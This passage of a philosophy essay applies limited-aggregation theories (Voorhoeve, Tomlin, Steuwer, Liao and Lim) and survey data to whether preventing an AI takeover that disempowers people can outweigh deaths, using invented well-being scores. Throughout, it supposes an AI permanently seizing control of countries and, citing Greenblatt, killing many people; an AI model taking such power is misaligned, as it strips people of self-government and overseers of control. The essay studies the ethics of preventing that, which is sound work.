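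A fairer comparison keeps the numbers the same. Suppose pirates are sailing to a remote island to kill the five people who live there. The islanders can stop the ship only by blowing up a channel, which will also kill a fisherman who happens to be there. Many people would reluctantly accept his death. Now suppose the ship is instead bringing a kind and competent governor, who will keep the islanders healthy and prosperous but never let them govern themselves again. Very few people would accept the fisherman's death to keep the governor out. If losing self-government were nearly as bad as dying, the two cases should look nearly the same.

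People accept the deaths of bystanders in real wars of independence and national defence. But those wars protect thousands or millions of people, who usually have reason to fear worse than a kind governor. Their number may help to justify the deaths, but it doesn't make any one person's loss greater.

Steinhoff has an answer for bystanders who are the defenders' fellow citizens. People build bridges even though workers will probably die, and they drive even though traffic kills about a million people a year. He imagines an injection that saves patients' noses and fingers but kills one patient in 10,000. If 100,000 people have it each year, about ten will die, yet each of them had good reason to take the risk. A citizen might also have good reason to accept a small risk of dying in a war to stay self-governing.

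This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only lives can justify risking lives. But if she can reasonably run a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, that shows only that self-government is worth at least a thousandth of her life to her. The reply also works only if the person who takes the risk is the one who benefits. A child in the invader's country, or the fisherman, gains nothing from the islanders' freedom. The same would be true of foreign patients who died because somebody disabled an AI that ran their hospitals.

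### What people say they would fight for

Many people say they would risk their lives for their country. McMahan mentions slogans such as "Better dead than red" and "Live free or die", and pollsters sometimes ask people whether they would fight.

Such polls are a poor measure of what self-government is worth. Pollsters usually don't specify what the enemy wants or how dangerous the fighting would be, and most people probably imagine an enemy who kills. Either answer commits people to nothing, and some may say yes because it sounds honourable, while others may say no because they are too old or distrust their government.

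The way states raise armies may be more revealing. Rodin points out that people need no persuading to defend their own lives, whereas states pay soldiers, honour them as heroes and keep the power to conscript them. This suggests that many people see a threat to their country's independence differently from a threat to their lives, though some may hope that others will do the fighting.

Ukrainians have had to think seriously about this question, and many have risked their lives to keep their country independent. But their willingness to fight doesn't show how much they value independence by itself, because Russia's 2022 invasion threatened their lives as well. They soon learned of the killings in Bucha, which gave them good reason to think that people would die under Russian rule too.

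Someone's sincere willingness to die for self-government shows only how much it matters to her. McMahan takes up Richard Norman's point that we should ask whether independence is worth killing a large number of people for, rather than whether it is worth dying for. Rodin adds that believing something is worth killing or dying for doesn't make it so, since some people have believed this about a family's honour. Similarly, a climber might accept a one in a hundred chance of death to reach the top of Everest, but that doesn't entitle her to let a stranger die so that she can get there.

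## Can many complaints of disempowerment outweigh one person's death?

One islander's loss of self-government seems much smaller than the fisherman's loss of his life, but an AI takeover could disempower billions of people. Under limited aggregation, their number matters only if each person's claim is serious enough to be weighed against a death.

Suppose a minister has one team of engineers, who can either stop an AI that is about to take permanent control of the country or repair the hospital system that keeps a young man alive. Neither danger is her fault, and she is choosing whom to save. Even if she should stop the takeover, it wouldn't follow that she may kill the young man to do so. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, makes the same point about letting a large number of headaches outweigh a life.

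### Voorhoeve's rule

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has worked out the most influential version of limited aggregation, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed the rule, and he defended it further in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). In plainer words, it has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
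2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The decision-maker should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, giving more weight to stronger ones.

Voorhoeve thinks a headache is too small to be relevant to a death, but that paraplegia is relevant, so enough cases of it can outweigh one death.

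Following Thomas Nagel, he thinks that adding up claims and comparing people one at a time are both reasonable ways to treat people as equals. His rule is a compromise between the two.

Voorhoeve decides whether a claim is too weak to be weighed against a stronger one by asking what a person could permissibly do for himself. Suppose a man is about to become paraplegic and a stranger is about to die, both from natural causes. The man can afford to treat only one of them, and nobody else can help. It would be admirable to save the stranger, but Voorhoeve thinks the man may treat himself. We can therefore sympathise with his wish to come first, in a sense that Voorhoeve takes from Adam Smith. If we were in his place and cared about ourselves as much as morality allows, we would want the same. This makes his claim relevant to the stranger's. But a man who is about to get a headache may not treat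 himself and let the stranger die, so his claim is irrelevant.

Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, explains why the headache sufferers can't complain if a rescuer ignores them. People may favour themselves to some extent, but even so, none of the sufferers could justifiably have put himself first. They can hardly expect a rescuer with no special reason to favour them to put them first.

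### Giving up freedom to save a stranger

Harsh disempowerment passes this test fairly easily. Suppose a woman of 20 is running for the last boat out before an AI confines everyone left behind. If she stops to help a stranger who is bleeding to death, she will miss the boat and spend the rest of her life in a cell. Stopping would be heroic, but few people would say she must do it.

Comfortable disempowerment is harder to judge. Suppose the boat is going to the last country that still governs itself, and if she misses it she will live in comfort under the AI. We could compare her with a man who finds a refugee drowning in a country where an unjust law bars anyone who rescues refugees from ever voting again. Most people would probably say he should rescue the refugee anyway. But his fellow citizens could still vote to change that law, so he would give up less than the woman would by missing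 the boat.

The scores invented earlier suggest a different answer. On those scores, a woman of 20 would lose 48 by dying, 42 through harsh disempowerment and 12 through comfortable disempowerment. A loss of 12 is equivalent to losing fifteen years of free life, and hardly anyone thinks people must give up fifteen years of their own lives to save a stranger. So if 12 is right, she is allowed to run for the boat, and her claim is relevant to a death. Someone who thinks she must stop to save the stranger should conclude that she would lose much less than 12, or that we owe strangers much more than we usually suppose.

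If the retired bus driver is 75 and has ten years left, she would lose only 2 from comfortable disempowerment, which is equivalent to two and a half years of free life. It is less clear that she could put avoiding this loss ahead of a 20-year-old's life. Some people's claims might therefore be relevant while others' were not, even though they all lived under the same AI.

The test is weaker outside cases like the boat, where only one person can help and the stranger is in front of her. Many people think it is permissible to go on holiday instead of paying for a distant stranger's medicine. If that made a holiday relevant to a life, enough missed holidays could outweigh a death.

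### Complaints that are not about well-being

Voorhoeve writes about health budgets, so he measures claims in health-related well-being. This measure leaves out the bus driver's complaint about living under unchecked power.

We could convert the young woman's complaint into well-being by asking how much well-being she would reasonably give up to avoid being under such power. If she would give up another 12 units, her whole complaint would come to 24, half of what she would lose by dying. However, she may have already counted her dislike of being under the AI's power when she scored her years at 0.6, in which case we would be counting the same loss twice.

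Alternatively, we could change the third clause so that the strength of a person's claim depends on all her reasons to object, as Scanlon would want. Voorhoeve's test would still work, because we can ask whether someone may let a stranger die rather than live under a master herself without first measuring her well-being. But the test only establishes whether her claim counts. The fifth clause adds claims up, so we would still need to know how much weight to give hers.

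### How many people it would take

Voorhoeve doesn't state relevance as a fraction, but a fraction makes his rule easier to compare with its rivals. In the table, everyone affected stands to lose as much as the young woman, and people who would be worse off get no extra weight.

| How strong a claim must be to count against a death | Harsh cases needed to outweigh one death | Comfortable cases needed to outweigh one death |
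|---|---|---|
| Any strength (full aggregation) | 2 | 5 |
| At least a quarter as strong | 2 | 5 |
| At least half as strong | 2 | No number is enough |
| As strong as the death (only the strongest claim decides) | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Two harsh cases come to 84, which is more than 48. Four comfortable cases come to exactly 48, so a fifth tips the balance.

With eight billion people involved, a tiny change in the cut-off can make a very large difference. If a claim against comfortable disempowerment is a quarter as strong as a claim against death, and the cut-off is also a quarter, then preventing everyone's disempowerment outweighs saving any number of people below two billion. With a cut-off even slightly higher, it doesn't outweigh saving one person.

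Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, mentions a suggestion by Alec Walen that would avoid this jump by gradually reducing a claim's weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows. Suppose a claim has full weight if it is as strong as the death, no weight if it is a fifth as strong or less, and steadily declining weight in between. A comfortable case would then keep a sixteenth of its weight and count as 0.75, so it would take 65 of them to outweigh a death. Eight billion such cases could still outweigh nearly 125 million deaths.

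The Dutch health system already uses a cut-off. According to *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023), a patient whose illness takes away less than a tenth of a healthy year each year has no claim on money that could pay for life-saving treatment. Comfortable disempowerment takes away 0.2 a year on the invented scores, so it would count if it were an illness. But the Dutch measure covers only health, so the healthy bus driver has lost nothing by that measure.

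The Dutch also give extra weight to people who are worse off. They will pay up to €20,000 for each healthy year gained if the yearly burden is between 0.1 and 0.4, and up to €80,000 if it is above 0.7. If we weighted the young woman's losses this way, it would take seventeen comfortable cases, instead of five, to outweigh a death.

The minister could believe that the takeover would be a disaster, and a worse outcome than the young man's death, and still think she owed it to him to save him. Rüger (2020), in *Aggregation with Constraints*, thinks the core idea of limited aggregation is that very strong individual claims sometimes make it wrong to bring about the best outcome.

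### Catastrophes that kill some people and disempower the rest

Greenblatt expects that a takeover would probably kill many people and leave the rest powerless. People on the same side would then have claims of different strengths, which makes Voorhoeve's fourth clause ambiguous. Tomlin points out that we could compare each claim with the strongest claim anywhere, or only with the strongest on the opposing side. He argues that both readings have absurd results.

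Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the claim it is compared with. The minister can either stop a takeover that would leave 100 people comfortable but disempowered, or contain an illness that would disable ten other people. Each person would lose 12 from the takeover or 24 from the illness. Since 12 is half of 24, all the claims count. She should stop the takeover, because it would cause a total loss of 1,200, compared with 240 from the illness.

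Now she learns that the takeover would also kill someone. If we compare every claim with the strongest claim overall, the 100 people's claims no longer count, because 12 is only a quarter of 48. This leaves 48 against 240, so she should let the takeover go ahead and contain the illness. The added death makes the takeover worse but gives her less reason to stop it. In Tomlin's version, a lifeboat crew on its way to rescue a group hears that someone in the group is dying, and its ethics adviser orders it to turn around.

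Comparing claims only with those on the opposing side has a different problem. Suppose the minister can save either one dying man, who would lose 48, or three people with the illness, who would lose 72 between them. She should save the three. Now suppose saving the man would also save three other people from comfortable disempowerment, while saving the three with the illness would also save a billion people from it. The three people added to the man's side count, because the strongest claim against them is only 24, and they raise his side's total to 84. The billion don't count, because the strongest claim against them is 48, so their side stays at 72. The minister should therefore switch to saving the man, even though far more people were added to the other side.

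Steuwer proposes an alternative, Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims. We start with the strongest claims and balance claims on one side against claims on the other until one side has some left over. Claims can balance each other only if they are relevant to each other. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto a whole class of claims that are irrelevant to hers if counting them would mean she is not saved.

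This gives better answers in both examples. In the first, two of the ten ill people balance the dying person, and sixteen of the disempowered balance the other eight. This leaves 84 disempowered people unbalanced, so the minister should stop the takeover. The dying person has no reason to veto the disempowered people's claims, because they help save her. In the second, the minister should still save the three ill people. The dying man would have lost to them even if nobody's disempowerment had counted, so a veto wouldn't help him.

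The veto also deals with an objection that Steuwer attributes to Joe Horton. Suppose the minister can save either a dying man or a billion people facing comfortable disempowerment. If a claim must be at least half as strong as his to count against it, the minister should save the man. Now add three people with the disabling illness to each side. Without a veto, two of the ill people on the billion's side balance the dying man, and the third balances one of the ill people on his side. The billion can then outweigh the two ill people left on his side. Adding the same claims to both sides would therefore allow comfortable disempowerment to outweigh a death. With the veto, the dying man can prevent this.

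Steuwer bases the veto on respect. Telling a dying man that we can't save him because we are busy preventing headaches would trivialise his situation. Telling him that we are busy preventing a billion people from permanently losing control of their government sounds much less insulting. But that may be because a billion is such a large number, and relevance is supposed to depend on how serious each claim is, not on how many there are. It sounds much worse to tell him that we are letting him die so that five people can keep their say in government.

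### Frances Kamm's sore throat

Frances Kamm imagines a choice between saving one person's life and saving another person's life while also curing a third person's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. She calls such benefits irrelevant utilities, because they are too small to affect a decision when others have so much more at stake. Steuwer agrees, and uses his veto to explain why. The first person can object to losing her life over something so minor.

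Now suppose the minister can either save one patient, or save another patient and also prevent a billion people's comfortable disempowerment. If comfortable disempowerment is irrelevant when a life is at stake, she may save either patient, or perhaps she should toss a coin, which is very hard to believe.

One response is to let irrelevant claims break ties, which Steuwer notes some philosophers would allow even for a sore throat. Another is to conclude that comfortable disempowerment is relevant to death after all, in which case enough cases of it could outweigh one death. The example supports the second response only slightly, because many people might also want a billion sprained ankles to break the tie.

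### Chains of slightly lesser harms

The cut-off of a half also leads to circular choices. Suppose the minister can help one person facing death, three people facing the disabling illness, or ten people facing comfortable disempowerment. Their losses total 48, 72 and 120. If she has only two of these options, she should help the three ill people rather than the dying person, and the ten rather than the three. But she should help the dying person rather than the ten, because each of the ten loses only 12, which is less than half of 48 and so doesn't count against it.

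Critics object that if the ten outweigh the three and the three outweigh the one, it seems that the ten should outweigh the one. A longer chain of smaller and smaller harms would then imply that enough headaches outweigh a death. Such a chain is especially easy to build between harsh and comfortable disempowerment, since we can imagine a hundred regimes that each watch people slightly less closely than the one before.

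When the minister has all three options, Voorhoeve would have her help the three ill people. The ten don't count, because one of the options is to save a life. Yet if saving that life became impossible, she should help the ten instead, even though she wasn't going to save it.

Voorhoeve defends this with a case about a spare room. You may keep the room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker, since taking her in would be generous but is not your duty. Then an old acquaintance, whom you had promised to let stay, asks for the room. You may no longer keep it empty just to protect your privacy, but you may give it to the asylum seeker instead of him. His request changes what you may do, even if you refuse it.

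Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems that these circles create. Mann thinks Voorhoeve's rule seems to get a case of this kind right but goes wrong in others. She suggests that a claim can give us a reason to choose one option over a particular alternative, but not a reason to choose it overall. This dispute matters for AI policy because governments rarely have only two options. If a minister could also delay the AI, or hand over only some powers, the weight of the bus driver's claim might depend on which other options were available.

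### A fixed line

These problems arise because a claim's relevance depends on which other claims are present. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) proposes a fixed threshold instead. Claims above it always count against one another, and claims below it never count against claims above it, so adding people to either side can't change whose claims count.

Liao and Lim draw the line at what people need to pursue basic activities such as close relationships, learning and play. Death, paralysis and even the loss of a finger are above the line, while liver spots are below it. Harsh disempowerment would normally be above it too. Comfortable disempowerment would probably be below it, because the bus driver can still see her grandchildren, read and paint. She also largely keeps control over the direction of her own life, which Liao and Lim include among these needs. They count the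 social skills needed to make friends as basic, but not the charisma needed to become a mayor.

If comfortable disempowerment is below the line, then saving one person's finger takes priority over preserving self-government for everyone on earth. This seems at least as hard to accept as turning the lifeboat around. Liao and Lim mention that we could base the line on Martha Nussbaum's list of human capabilities instead. Her list includes taking part in politics, as a form of control over one's environment. Comfortable disempowerment would then be above the line, and five cases of it could outweigh a death. So the fixed line avoids Tomlin's problems, but we still have to decide how much a say in politics matters.

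### What surveys have found

Two surveys have tested whether people agree with limited aggregation. Voorhoeve reports the earlier one, from a 2015 master's dissertation by K. Rueger. Rueger asked 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list, whether any number of cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one young adult's life, and then asked the same about mild, day-long headaches.

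Luptakova and Voorhoeve surveyed a more representative sample of the British public online. The survey compared a fatal immune disorder, paraplegia and a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. They kept 389 of the 446 responses, mainly excluding people who did not rank the illnesses in the expected order of severity. People first chose between curing 100 patients of the fatal disorder and curing 100 patients of one of the other illnesses. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many of the other patients would have to be cured for the two options to be equally good, or that no number would be enough.

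| View that the answers fit | Earlier survey (532 people) | British survey (389 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh death, but no number of minor harms can | 63.9% | 33% |
| No number of either can outweigh death | 31.2% | 12% |
| Enough cases of either can outweigh death | 4.1% | 12% |
| None of these | 0.8% | 44% |

The earlier sample was unrepresentative even of philosophers, since people interested in aggregation were probably more likely to take part. In the British survey, 71% said that no number of nail cases would be enough, while 13% said this about paraplegia. Most of those who fitted none of the views gave equal priority to 100 people with the fatal disorder and 100 with paraplegia. They may have been reluctant to choose, or they may have thought, like the philosopher John Taurek, that a bystander may choose to help anyone who could permissibly have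 saved himself. If Taurek is right, a minister who had to choose between preventing 100 deaths and preventing 100 cases of harsh disempowerment could permissibly do either.

Neither survey tested anything like disempowerment. The lesser harms were all bodily, nobody had caused them, and they took away nobody's rights. Luptakova and Voorhoeve warn against extrapolating confidently to other conditions. On their 100-point scale of how hard each illness is to live with, people rated paraplegia about 23 points below the fatal disorder and the nail disease about 82 points below it. On the invented scores, harsh disempowerment is about 13% less bad than death and comfortable disempowerment 75% less bad. This would put the harsh case closer to paraplegia and the comfortable case closer to the nail disease. But the two scales measure different things, and many people who would never let any number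 of cases of nail disease outweigh a death might feel differently about the loss of self-government.

### When the same people face both dangers

Luptakova and Voorhoeve assume that the two groups of patients don't overlap. With AI, the same people may face both dangers. Suppose the minister can stop the takeover only by shutting down systems that run the country's power and hospitals, which would expose everyone to a 1% risk of death. On the earlier scores, the young woman and the man of 75 should each accept any risk of death below 25% to avoid comfortable disempowerment, so both have good reason to want the minister to go ahead. This conclusion doesn't require adding up different people's claims, because each person is weighing two dangers to their own life.

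If a similar shutdown exposed all eight billion people to separate 1% risks of death, about 80 million would die. Some contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. They could accept this shutdown, much as Steinhoff accepts an injection that protects everyone who has it but kills a few. Others look at what will actually happen to people, so they would compare someone who loses 48 with someone who would otherwise have lost 12. If a claim must be at least half as strong as the competing claim to count, the loss of 12 is too small, and they would have to reject the shutdown. If the minister knew that the victims would be people on ventilators, their risk would be close to 100% rather than 1%, and she would again be choosing between different people.

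The conflict is smaller if the 1% risk is a risk of extinction. Everyone now alive would then survive or die together, so nobody would keep their freedom at the cost of someone else's life. People could still disagree about whether the risk was worth taking. A 20-year-old man who didn't care who governed him would have a complaint worth 0.48 (1% of 48) against being exposed to the risk, while others his age would have complaints worth 12 against being disempowered.
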